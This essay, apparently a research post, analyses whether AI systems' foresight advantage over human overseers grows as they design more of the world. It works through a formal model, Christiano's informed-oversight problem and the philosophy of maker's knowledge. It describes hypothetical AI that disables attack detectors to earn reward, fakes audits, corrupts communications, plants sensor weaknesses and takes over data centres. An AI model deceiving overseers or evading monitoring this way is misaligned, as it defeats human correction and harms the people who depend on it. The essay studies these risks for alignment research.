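# Does an AI's advantage over human overseers grow as AI builds more of the world?

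## What it means for a consequence to be designed and not predicted

AI oversight means judging whether what an AI system has done, or proposes to do, is acceptable. The overseer is the person or group who makes that judgement, together with the tools they use. An engineer who reads code written by a model before it goes live is an overseer. So is a team that scores a model's answers during training to make it produce more answers like the ones that scored well. In both cases, the judgement depends on consequences, such as what the code will do when it runs or what will happen to someone who follows the model's advice.

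One party can often see consequences that another misses, and one possible reason is that the first party built the thing. An engineer who adds a second pump to a waterworks knows which failure it guards against, while a later inspector has to work out why there are two. As AI systems write more software, and perhaps go on to design infrastructure and institutions, the AI will more often be in the engineer's position and its human overseers in the inspector's. The overseers may then be able to foresee less and less of what the systems around them will do. But a world with more designed things in it might also be easier to inspect, because designed things, unlike rivers, tend to come with structure, plans and tests.

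### What an overseer has to know

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of an AI that defends a computer network. The network's owner trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. The owner can't see attacks directly, only signs such as alerts and logs, and so gives a high reward whenever it looks as though nobody got in. An AI that searches for the action with the highest reward is then searching for one after which the owner will conclude "I wasn't attacked". It can keep attackers out or disable whatever would have let the owner notice an attack, and both earn the same reward. Christiano points out that the same argument applies to money, because an AI with the job of acquiring resources can convince its owner that the resources are there when they are not.

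Watching more closely does not fix this by itself. The owner could record every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a sequence of bits that looks harmless can do a great deal of damage. The owner lacks the agent's understanding of what those bits will do. Informed oversight is the problem of making sure an overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows about its own action.

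This requires less than understanding everything about how the agent works. For example, running a linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data, is far easier than choosing the line's slope by hand, so in a sense the procedure does something its user could not easily do. But the fitted line probably contains no fact about the world that the user lacks, so a user who relies on it doesn't need to worry about anything hidden.

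A commenter asked Christiano online why the overseer couldn't just give a low score to any action it doesn't understand, or make the agent explain each action. Christiano first answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer who rejects them all ends up with a less useful AI than a rival who allows them. If the overseer allows them because similar actions have worked before, the original problem returns, since the agent may know that this one only looks good. Explanations are of limited help because an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval has no reason to offer one. Some of what an agent knows also comes from complicated patterns across its training data, which a hint may not be enough to reveal.

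The answer about cost is weaker than the others. It shows that refusing actions whose consequences people don't understand is expensive, and whoever runs a hospital's drug-dispensing system might gladly pay. But refusal is also hard to carry out, because any real action has many consequences people understand and many they don't, and the overseer can't rule out consequences that never came to mind.

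### The river and the dam

In the network example, the AI knows something about its own action that the owner doesn't. It could have gained that knowledge in two different ways, which are easier to see in an example about a river.

A hydrologist predicts a river's floods from rainfall records, snow depth and gauge readings. The river behaves the same way whoever is forecasting it. A second hydrologist with the same data and training will do about as well, and a third with better gauges will do better. The floods they predict are forecast consequences, meaning outcomes that an agent predicts in a part of the world it did not design.

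Suppose an engineer designs a dam upstream and writes the schedule for its gates. When the water behind the dam reaches 40 metres, two gates open, and a low road downstream floods within a few hours. The engineer knows this without studying the river's past floods, because they chose the 40-metre threshold and checked the map when they did. A stranger could learn this by measuring the gates or by watching the releases for years. Either would take a lot of work, and if the schedule has a special rule for a once-in-a-century storm, years of watching may never reveal it.

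The flooded road is an authored consequence. This means it follows from a feature the designer chose in order to produce it, or chose knowing it would follow. The engineer didn't want the road to flood, but knew it would and accepted that to keep water from going over the top of the dam. An overseer who asked only what the designer was aiming at would miss the flooding.

Most real outcomes are partly designed and partly predicted. The engineer's design determines that the road floods if the reservoir reaches 40 metres. But predicting that the road will flood next March also requires a forecast of rain, which the engineer is no better placed to make than the hydrologist.

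A design can also have consequences that nobody designed. Perhaps the gates shake when they are a third open, and after ten years the shaking cracks the concrete. The engineer's choices caused the crack, but the engineer didn't intend it and will be as surprised as everyone else. In software, the equivalent is a bug. So the builder has a head start only on the consequences they considered when choosing the design.

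### Understanding one's own decisions

Christiano took a position on the size of that head start in the same discussion, after the commenter suggested that the overseer ask how much they would approve of each proposed action if they had come up with it themselves. An overseer who judged that way would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences that nobody foresaw. But the same would happen if the overseer made the decisions alone, so it is unclear what is lost by handing them to the agent.

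Christiano's reply was that the two situations differ. People who make a sophisticated decision themselves understand why it works. An overseer who approves somebody else's decision may not. Christiano allowed two exceptions. The decider may have hit on a great action by luck, in which case the luck could as easily have gone the other way. Or the decider may have run a very powerful search through possible actions and taken whatever came out on top, and Christiano regards such searches as frightening for the same reason that an agent's unexplained proposals are. (Designs that come out of a search matter a good deal to what a maker can know.)

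The commenter replied with a harder case. It built on Christiano's concession that people often trust an action because similar actions have gone well before, and that an overseer who gives up this kind of reasoning gives up a lot. Suppose, the commenter said, that I have an imperfect detector of network attacks, and I try several things to protect my network. One of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack. I see a good result and do much more of the same. I made all of these decisions myself, without ever understanding why they seemed to work.

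This objection succeeds against Christiano's original reply, because many human decisions come from neither luck nor a powerful search and still rest more on habit and past results than on understanding. The narrower claim that survives is that someone who picks an action because of a chain of reasons has those reasons, and the person who receives the action doesn't automatically get them. The commenter's network owner had no such chain of reasons, and so could foresee the consequences no better than a bystander. The definition of an authored consequence already accounts for this, because it requires the designer to have chosen the feature for the sake of the outcome or knowing it would follow.

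### Two advantages that are easy to confuse

Authorship advantage is how much better a designer foresees a system's consequences than an equally able inspector who sees only the finished system. With AI, one could test this using two copies of the same model. The first copy designs something, and the second receives only the result, without the design record (the plans, reasons, rejected options and test results). Both then answer the same questions about what the system will do, with the same time to answer. Since the copies are equally able, any lead the first one shows comes from having designed the system.

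An AI's competence advantage is how much better it foresees a system's consequences than people do because it reads and reasons better or faster, no matter who made the system. One could isolate this advantage by giving an AI and a human engineer a program neither of them wrote, such as thirty-year-old banking software whose programmers have all retired. If the AI foresees more of what the software will do, its advantage doesn't come from having written it.

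An invented example shows how the authorship and competence advantages add up. An AI that designed a traffic-control program answers 100 questions about how the program will behave in unusual conditions, and gets 90 right. A second copy of the AI, given only the finished program, gets 75. A human engineer given the same program and the same time gets 45. The authorship advantage is then 15 questions (90 minus 75), and the competence advantage is 30 (75 minus 45). The foresight gap is the share of consequences that the designer foresees and the engineer misses, whatever the cause. Here it is 45 in 100, if the designer also got right the 45 questions that the engineer did.

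The first advantage can exist without the second, even when the inspector is more intelligent. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes this case formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. A hands over a piece of work y and receives a reward B(y), but B cares about the work's true value, U(y). The arrangement is sound if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A, using everything it knows, can't predict which way the estimate will be wrong. A then expects B(y) and U(y) to be equal on average, so the work A expects to earn the highest reward is also the work it expects to be most valuable. B's greater intelligence doesn't guarantee an efficient estimate, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

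In one of jessicat's examples, A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and submits only some of the squares. The submission has value if those squares belong to a complete solution. A knows they do, because A took them from one. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions B finds don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether those squares are part of a complete solution.

Another example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is quick to run forwards and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, is a common one. Suppose a string is valuable if it comes from an input that begins with 111. A picks such an input, runs the function once and gives B only the output. B can do little except try inputs to find out whether the string is valuable. If the part after 111 is 128 bits long, there are 2^128 possibilities,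 or about 3 × 10^38. No realistic difference in intelligence would make up for A's advantage, which comes only from starting with the input.

These are extreme cases that jessicat chose because their solutions are easy to produce and hard to check. An ordinary program or bridge is not a one-way function. The examples prove that an authorship advantage can be enormous, but they don't establish its usual size.

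One participant in the same series of discussions ran the two advantages together by offering lobbyists and spies as real-life cases of agents whose plans look fine to the people checking them. The commenter objected that a lobbyist knows details the politician doesn't and also has more time to think about the issue, so the example mixes better information with more thinking. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is supposed to see what the agent sees and have more computing power than the agent. The participant agreed that the comparison was imperfect and was unsure what would happen with a stronger overseer. Christiano's standard is that the overseer must be more capable than the agent in the sense of knowing everything the agent knows.

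The distinction also affects what people can do about the gap. An overseer who is merely slower than the AI can have another, equally fast AI read the system, and if that assistant is trustworthy, most of the competence advantage disappears. The authorship advantage remains because the assistant, like the second copy in the test, lacks what the designer knew. To reduce it, someone has to pass on that knowledge, or the assistant has to work it out from the finished system.

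### Two readings of the question

Whether AI's advantage over its overseers grows as AI builds more of the world can mean two things. The first is about individual systems, and whether the designer's lead over an equally able inspector will be larger for a system an AI designs in five years than for one an AI designs this year. Researchers could study this with experiments on pairs of models like the pair described above.

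On the other reading, the question covers every important consequence in the world, whether it comes from rivers, markets or software. The question is then whether the share of these consequences that AI systems foresee and human overseers do not is rising. Experiments on single systems are not enough to answer this. The answer also depends on the AI-built share, which is the fraction of important consequences that come from systems designed mainly by AI.

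Answering the question under one reading doesn't answer it under the other. The designer's lead could stay at 15 questions in 100 for every system while a change in the mix of systems greatly altered the worldwide share. Or the lead could double in a kind of system so rare that the worldwide share hardly changed.

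## The argument that the advantage grows

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is the most detailed account of how people could lose track of a world that machines build. In this short piece of fiction, the economy booms for years and people mostly get what they ask for, but they gradually lose any idea of how they get it. This happens in stages, only some of which have to do with who designed what.

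### From judging designs to judging results

At the start of the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping. They help design the factories and the robots inside them, and they invest money based on forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. They also design new AI systems, and robots build the data centres. Nobody is sure whether the boom is a bubble, but it more or less makes sense to people, who can see what the solar farms and trucks are for.

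Then the designs become too hard to judge. An engineer looking at a proposed factory can't tell exactly what its robots will do, or whether the plan gives up too much robustness to save money. Investments rest on strange claims about where the economy will be in six months, and war plans involve billions of drones. Until this point, people could train a design system by rewarding plans that looked good. Once they can't tell good plans from bad ones, they have to reward results they can observe, such as whether the factory's products sell, their savings grow and the city survives the war game.

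An AI can fake a result, and the early fakes are clumsy. An AI financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money. An AI running a factory colludes with the auditors to report high earnings when there is no revenue. In a war game, AI drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that the city seems safe. People respond sensibly. They penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light months later, use the corrected figures when someone revises an audit, and also check on the city by satellite. The AI systems learn from this that their results must keep looking good into the next year.

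In this scenario, people add another check each time they fix a problem. They audit the auditors and install a hundred cameras so that the system still works if one fails. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and research systems produce machines that people can test but not explain. Chief executives still talk fluently about their companies because AI assistants write their talking points. When drones begin to rob and kidnap people, new rules and surveillance make the attacks traceable, and cities become safe again. People know that the arrangement works because they can see that they're safe, but they don't know how it works.

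By the last stage, machines have built the sensors, the lines that carry the readings and the systems that interpret them. An inspector who wants to know whether a factory makes household goods or weapons has to ask another AI. If the inspector takes the factory apart, it contains many components they can't identify, and they can trace one along the supply chain without learning what it is for. AI auditors don't help either, because those trained to be sceptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate, and the others report none. Finally, the AI systems break into the sensors, seize the data centres and make the training records permanently show good news. They stop or kill anyone who might interfere, and none of this appears in any report.

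Most of what people lose in this story has little to do with authorship. The factory would baffle the engineer whoever designed it, so the AI's advantage there is mainly one of competence. The advantage of being the designer is clearest in the sensors. Christiano explained to a reader that the machines building the sensor networks deliberately include weaknesses to help attackers who will keep up the appearance that nothing is wrong. These weaknesses are authored consequences, so the designer already knows where they are, while an equally able inspector has to find them.

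### How likely Christiano thinks this is

In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and things end worse than he expects. He guessed that the story sits at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Multiplying the three figures would not give the story's probability, because a harder alignment problem also makes a bad ending more likely. The story also assumes that every AI's goal is a natural extension of what people rewarded it for, which is for things to look good, and that none has picked up an unrelated goal by accident. The word "outer" in the title refers to this assumption, which Christiano considers among the story's least realistic.

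The story grew out of a more general argument in Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Some goals are much easier to measure than others. Reported crimes are easier to count than prevented ones, for example, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it is better suited to measurable goals. People therefore pursue measurable substitutes for what they want, and adjust each one when it stops matching what they want. As the world gets more complicated, human reasoning can no longer work out these adjustments, so they too have to be found by trial and error, using another measurable goal.

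The second half of the 2019 essay adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Society could try to suppress them, but this works only while whoever is suppressing them knows more than they do. If AI systems can outthink people, people have to automate the suppression too. The 2021 story also has automated checking, but no influence-seeking systems. If that story is coherent, overseers could lose track of what is happening in the world even when every AI is pursuing roughly the goal it was rewarded for.

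In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described a default picture in which people have "less and less idea what's going on". Christiano compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but somehow nothing ever happens and nobody can be held responsible. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already allows for the chance that alignment goes well. In a later workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano put the probability of the outcomes it describes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them "very likely".

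These numbers are about catastrophe, not how likely people are to lose their understanding. In the talk, Christiano expected much of that loss to happen even if things go well. His hopeful futures also have AI systems checking other AI systems, and he didn't regard this as bad in itself. Most people today couldn't explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse, but they trust that somebody could. He expects that for many important things there will no longer be such a person.

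One reader of the 2021 story doubted this. The reader wrote that today's technology is already enormously complex, yet somebody knows how it works at each layer. A mining robot designed by AI might look like a cross between an animal and a work of art, but people would still get reports on how well it performs for its cost. Christiano agreed that this was the key question. But he worries about understanding that is based on reports of outcomes, because they're a poor guide to a failure that hasn't happened yet. Reducing the number of near misses may also just turn them into disasters.

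I think the reader is right about the present and that the reply doesn't show the future will be different. It shows that if people have only performance reports to rely on, those reports won't protect them. Whether people will end up in that position depends on several claims that the story doesn't separate.

### Five premises

Without the drones and the Ponzi scheme, the case for a growing foresight gap comes down to five premises.

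- AI systems design a growing share of the things that have important consequences.
- An AI that designs something foresees much of what it will do.
- People foresee less of it than the AI does.
- Inspecting the finished thing doesn't make up the difference.
- The tools that people inspect with also become AI-built.

The premise about tools rules out an obvious reply, that people who can't follow a design can ask an AI to read it for them. In the story they do this constantly, but it fails because they can't check the AI that does the reading. Something milder may already be happening in academic peer review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites an estimate that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had more to read than they had time for, and AI tools were available, so some of the checking became automated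 without anyone deciding that it should be.

The list also omits whether the AI tells people about the consequences it foresees. If it did, they could foresee them too. In the story, the AI systems keep quiet because training has rewarded them for good appearances. An honest AI would have no such reason to keep quiet. All five premises can still hold if the AI is honest, but the gap would last only if people lacked the time or background to understand what it told them.

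### A model of the gap

Simple algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let s, the AI-built share, be the fraction of the world's important consequences that comes from AI-built systems. The remaining 1 − s comes from everything else, including rivers, markets and the things people design. For AI-built systems, let b be the fraction of consequences that the builder foresees, r the fraction that an equally able AI foresees from reading the finished system, and h the fraction that people foresee with whatever tools they have. For everything else, let the gap g be the fraction of consequences that AI systems foresee and people don't.

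If people foresee nothing that the builder misses, the gap on AI-built systems is b − h. The foresight gap for the whole world, G, is then the average of the two gaps, weighted by how much of the world each covers:

G = s(b − h) + (1 − s)g

As in the traffic-control example, the first gap splits into an authorship advantage, b − r, and a competence advantage, r − h.

To see what happens as AI builds more, collect the terms that contain s:

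G = g + s(b − h − g)

When AI has built nothing, G equals g. As s goes up, G rises if b − h is greater than g and falls if it is smaller. So AI building more of the world widens the gap only if people are further behind AI on what AI built than on everything else. It isn't enough that AI knows more than people do about what it built. AI may also be much better than people at forecasting a river's floods, and replacing that river with a dam people understand fairly well would narrow the gap.

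The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that builders foresee 90% of consequences (b = 0.9), that equally able AI readers foresee 80% (r = 0.8), and that the gap on everything else is 20% (g = 0.2). The AI-built share rises from 20% to 80%.

If people foresee half of what AI-built systems will do (h = 0.5), then b − h is 0.4, which is more than g. The gap G grows by half, from 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the argument holds in this case.

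Now suppose that AI-built systems have good enough structure and records for people to foresee as much as the AI reader does (h = 0.8). Then b − h is only 0.1, and G falls from 0.18 to 0.12 as s rises. The builder's head start over the reader adds more to G than before, because s(b − r) rises from 0.02 to 0.08. But the contribution from everything else falls by more, from 0.16 to 0.04, because AI has built more of the world and less of it is left.

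As AI builds more of the world, the part of its advantage that comes from authorship can grow even if the total foresight gap does not. The authorship part grows whenever AI builds more and builders foresee more than equally able readers. The total gap grows only if people are also bad enough at foreseeing what AI-built things will do.

### When people read a tenth of it

Both cases assume that somebody reads each system. People might understand AI-built systems well when they read them, but not read most of them. Suppose they foresee 80% of the consequences of a system they have read and, relying on summaries and experience with similar systems, 20% of the consequences of one they haven't. If they read a tenth of the output, they foresee 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 of the consequences overall. At an AI-built share of 0.8, G is then about 0.55.

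The table breaks down the gap at that share.

| People's foresight of AI-built systems | G at s = 0.2 | G at s = 0.8 | Authorship part at 0.8 | Competence part at 0.8 | Everything else at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as an AI reader's (h = 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Half of consequences (h = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Good, but only a tenth read (h = 0.26) | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

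The largest gap in the table comes from the amount there is to read, so it could exist even if every design were easy to understand. It counts as a competence advantage because AI reads faster than humans. The designer's head start makes up two thirds of the smallest gap and about a seventh of the largest.

If human attention is fixed, the fraction of AI's output that people read quickly falls to a tenth as AI builds more. Suppose people have just enough time to read everything AI builds when its share is 0.2. If the share rises to 0.8 and the world otherwise stays the same size, there is four times as much to read, so people read a quarter of it and G is 0.48. If the total amount of building also grows two and a half times, they read a tenth. With these numbers, people would have to read at least five sixths of AI's output to stop G from rising with s.

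Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, volume should overwhelm oversight when reviewers answer for the errors they let through, their capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more material. Once the volume stays above capacity, review continues in name only.

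People can do better than reading at random, though. If the tenth they read contains half of the important consequences, they foresee 0.5 overall, and G drops from 0.55 to 0.36. But someone has to know where the important consequences are before reading, which is easier when they come from a payment system than when they come from a weakness planted in a sensor.

People can also use an AI reader. Suppose they foresee 0.5 of the consequences unaided, while the AI reader foresees 0.8. To stop G from rising with s, people need to reach 0.7, so two thirds of the consequences that only the reader foresees must reach them intact. The premise about tools amounts to a claim that less than two thirds will. This is hard to settle because people can't directly see which findings the reader left out.

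*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents the published model closest to this one. In its economy, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking the result can fall. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Some work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms have an incentive to deploy it anyway because others bear part of the risk.

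That result supports the reading-a-tenth case but is little evidence about authorship. People in the model fall behind because checking is expensive, and they would fall just as far behind if the AI agents had no special insight into their own work. The gap also widens because of the cost curves that Catalini and colleagues assume. If good specifications or machine-checked proofs made checking cheaper as fast as building gets cheaper, the gap would not have to widen. Catalini and colleagues argue that society can avoid the bad outcome by investing in verification as fast as it invests in AI agents.

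Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, arguing that the checker and the builder share blind spots and so give people false confidence. This danger is real, but it differs slightly from the one in the premise about tools. The foresight gap widens when an AI reader misses something the builder knows, or notices it and doesn't report it. If the builder and the reader both miss a consequence, the gap doesn't widen, because no AI foresees it.

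### What the formula takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that the builder foresees everything people foresee, which isn't always true. A nurse may know that night-shift staff will ignore a certain alarm, while the AI that designed it does not. Suppose the builder foresees 90% of consequences and people independently foresee 80%. The builder then foresees 18% that people miss (0.9 × 0.2), and people foresee 8% that the builder misses (0.1 × 0.8). The formula would give a gap of 10%, the difference between 18% and 8%.

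So the formula understates how much only the builder knows, and it does not show what only people know. With 18% in place of 10%, G still falls as the AI-built share rises, but only from about 0.20 to 0.18, so the favourable case is more fragile than it looked. But overseers who know things the designer doesn't are in a better position than the gap alone indicates, because they can catch some of the designer's mistakes.

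The formula also keeps b fixed at 0.9 however much AI builds. When many AI-built systems interact, they may produce consequences that no designer foresaw. If that brought b down to 0.7 while people still foresaw half, b − h would be 0.2, the same as g, and G would stay at 0.2 no matter how much AI built. The gap would be smaller only because the AI systems foresaw less, with people no better informed than before, so a small foresight gap doesn't mean a safe world.

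Holding g fixed is just as questionable. AI systems may become better at forecasting weather and markets, and if g rose to 0.4 while people foresaw half of what AI-built systems do, G would be 0.4 at any AI-built share. That large increase in the advantage would come from better forecasting, regardless of how much AI had built. It also matters what AI-built systems replace. A single g averages over things as different as a river and a thirty-year-old banking program. If AI mostly replaces old software that people can barely follow, the gap can shrink even when a calculation using the average g predicts growth.

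People's own foresight may not stay constant either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how people lose the ability to check work when they stop doing it. The closest evidence it cites is from medicine, where doctors found less in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics had introduced AI-assisted detection. Catalini and colleagues describe a slower decline, in which automating the routine tasks that juniors learn from leaves fewer experts who can check difficult tasks later. If h fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while the AI-built share rose from 0.2 to 0.8, G would double from 0.18 to 0.36. If h had stayed at 0.8, G would have fallen to 0.12.

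Finally, the formula counts all important consequences equally. A gap of 0.36 made up of small inefficiencies would be only a nuisance, but in Christiano's story, people could have foreseen 99 of every 100 consequences of the sensor network and still lost everything if the one they missed was the weakness its designer had put there.

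## What a maker knows that an inspector does not

The figure used so far for the designer's head start is invented, and real makers might have a larger head start or none. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone wrote software, and some took the extreme position that only the maker of a thing truly knows it.

### The true and the made

*Knowing-through-Making in Chemistry and Biology* (Schummer, 2021) traces the idea that we know things by making them back two thousand years, to Philo of Alexandria. He held that people can have no first-hand knowledge of nature because they were not there when it came into being. The best-known statement of the idea is by Giambattista Vico, a philosopher in Naples, who wrote in 1710 that "the true and the made are convertible". By "convertible" he meant interchangeable, so that knowing something fully is the same as having made it.

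Vico was arguing against Descartes, who looked for certainty in ideas too clear to doubt. According to Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, Vico replied that being aware of something is different from knowing it. Someone with toothache can't doubt the pain, but can't tell from the pain what is wrong with the tooth. For Vico, knowing something means knowing its causes, and the person who knows them is the one who set them going. God therefore knows nature completely, having made it. People know geometry and arithmetic because they made the points, lines and numbers. An experimenter who reproduces a natural phenomenon partly knows it.

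In later work Vico applied the principle to laws, languages and myths, on the grounds that human beings made those too. This step is shakier, because the Romans, not Vico's readers, made Roman law. Vico also has to claim that people can imagine their way into the minds of earlier makers because they have the same kind of mind. The historian Perez Zagorin objected that history is, if anything, harder to know than nature, since so much of it reaches us in ambiguous language. Esposito answers that Vico was trying to trace how human minds and institutions develop, not to reconstruct the past from documents as a modern historian does. That defends Vico's project, but a reader who wants to know what one particular Roman law was for still has to guess at the lawmaker's reasons, even if having the same kind of mind makes those guesses better.

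Thomas Hobbes had made a similar argument in 1656 that shows more clearly what the maker gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’ Philosophy of Science* explains that Hobbes thought science requires knowledge of actual causes. With natural things, we see the effects and reason backwards, but we can reach only possible causes because different causes can produce the same effect. In geometry, we start from the cause. Someone who draws a circle with a compass knows that every point on it is equally far from the centre, because the compass stayed open at the same width. Someone given only the drawing has to measure it, and could still miss a flat spot between two of the measured points after a hundred measurements.

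Hobbes put politics on the same footing as geometry: "civil philosophy is demonstrable because we make the commonwealth ourselves". On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes's laws of nature work like a recipe. The definition of a line tells you how to make one, by moving a point, and the laws tell people how to make peace. (The word "we" hides a difficulty, since no single person makes a state.)

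People who haven't made a thing must rely on what Hobbes called prudence, the expectation that what followed last time will follow again. More experience improves their predictions, but one small change in the circumstances can make even the most experienced observer wrong. The stranger who has watched the dam's gates for years may still wrongly predict what they will do in a once-in-a-century storm, having never seen the rule for it.

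The argument is strongest for circles, because a geometric circle can't differ from its plan. Hobbes accepted that physics is different. An explanation in physics mixes geometry with observation, and it can establish at most that certain consequences follow if nature works as supposed. The dam engineer's knowledge is conditional in the same way. The gates open at 40 metres if the water gauge isn't stuck, and the engineer can't know whether it is stuck just from having designed the schedule.

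Schummer separates two versions of the idea that we know things by making them. In the strong version, nobody can know what they haven't made. This would rule out most astronomical knowledge, because nobody has made a galaxy. In the weak version, making is one way to get some kinds of knowledge, under some conditions. Only the weak version is believable, so whether a maker knows more than an inspector depends almost entirely on those conditions.

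### Sugar in the coffee

Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, asks what a maker has that a witness lacks when both are right about the same fact. His example is a game of chess. Alice moves her king's pawn forward two squares, and Bob, her opponent, sees her do it. Carol is in another room and learns of the move only when somebody announces it to all three of them. Alice and Bob learn nothing from the announcement because they already have the information. All three now have the same information, so Alice's advantage can't be that she knows an extra fact.

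Alice and Bob can justify their knowledge in different ways. Bob knows where the pawn is because he saw it, while Alice knows because she put it there. Floridi calls Alice's kind of knowledge *ab anteriori*, to distinguish it from knowledge gained by observation or by reasoning alone. A person has it when they know a statement is true because they acted to make it true. In another example, Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee while he is out of the kitchen. Bob has to taste the coffee or ask her to find out that it is sweetened, but Alice already knows because she added the sugar.

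The maker's lead is easy to remove when it consists of a single fact. Once Alice says "it has sugar in it", Bob knows what she knows. She could also explain that she moved the pawn as part of a particular opening strategy, which isn't visible on the board. But a large program has many thousands of features, most of which somebody chose for a reason, and nobody will explain them all.

Floridi also assumes throughout that Alice succeeded, and deliberately leaves out the case where she reached for the salt. This is reasonable for a philosopher defining a kind of knowledge, since a false belief isn't knowledge, but it omits the case that matters most to an engineer. If Alice did pick up the salt, she is wrong but more confident than Bob, and he will discover the mistake before she does. A maker's beliefs about the finished thing are really beliefs about the plan, so they are accurate only to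 the extent that the thing matches the plan.

Bob can also do more than taste. Schummer complains that philosophers tend to picture a scientist as a spectator, when chemists mostly learn about substances by changing them. In 1874 the chemist Wilhelm Körner wanted to tell apart three compounds that have the same elements and very similar properties, and differ only in where two groups of atoms sit on a ring. He swapped one hydrogen atom in each compound for a chlorine atom and counted how many different products came out. One compound gives one product, another gives two, and the third gives three. The chemist can therefore find out how a substance is built without having built it. This works because chemistry had already narrowed the possibilities to three. An inspector who opens up an unfamiliar machine rarely has such a short list.

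### Naur's compiler

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) makes the best-known case that the makers of software know something its inspectors do not. He argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are by-products. Naur calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

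Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a computer. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group A gave them the full program text with notes, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B then sent group A their plans for adding the new features. In several major cases, the plans didn't use facilities already in the compiler's structure, and instead added patches that would have ruined that structure. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing design. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

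According to Naur, programmers with the theory can do three things that no document fully equips a newcomer to do. They can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, explain why that part is the way it is, and see which existing feature a new demand resembles. Naur thinks this last ability can't be written down even in principle, because people recognise such resemblances as they recognise a face or a tune, without a list of criteria.

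The compiler story is good evidence that the documents weren't enough, but I think it supports a smaller conclusion than Naur draws. By his own account, the documentation covered at length the facilities that group B overlooked. A reader with more time or a better memory might have made use of that information, so part of group A's lead may have come from competence or familiarity rather than authorship. Group A also read group B's plans and talked to them, and group B learned at least part of the theory that way after failing to get it from the documents.

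Naur's other case, a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, points the same way. The programmers who installed it and tracked down its faults relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the individual sites, who had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, kept running into problems that these experts solved easily. But Naur reports only that the experts had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. He doesn't say that they designed it. Being present while others make the decisions, and then working with the result, may give someone nearly as much understanding of a system as making the decisions would.

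### What the maker can pass on

The idea of a theory in the maker's head is hard to test as a whole. It is easier to ask what a maker could tell an inspector, which is roughly three things: the reasons for each feature, the options the maker rejected, and the secrets.

A maker can state reasons and purposes, often in a single sentence. "The second pump is there in case the first one loses power" saves the waterworks inspector a day of puzzling. But nobody can state every reason, because each rests on others, such as why a power cut seemed more likely than a burst pipe. Naur argues that these reasons always rest in the end on a judgement that the programmer can't justify any further. In practice, makers stop explaining much earlier, when they get bored or think the rest is obvious. The inspector can then ask about the parts that weren't obvious. An inspector can also work out many purposes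 unaided. Most people who find two pumps connected to the same pipe will guess that one is a spare.

Rejected options are harder to recover because they leave no trace in the finished work. Say the dam's engineer first set the gates to open at 38 metres, then changed this to 40 after calculating that a campsite downstream would flood every spring. The finished schedule lists only the 40. An inspector who thinks 38 would be safer has no way of knowing that the engineer already considered and rejected it. Naur goes further, arguing that a program's simplicity and good structure only make sense by comparison with other programs that might have been written, which exist "only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding".

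The engineer could have written down the campsite in a minute. But the options a designer dismisses in half a second, almost without noticing, never get written down. Losing them does more harm to someone changing the system than to someone only predicting what it will do. If nobody changes the dam, an inspector can predict that the road will flood without having heard of the campsite.

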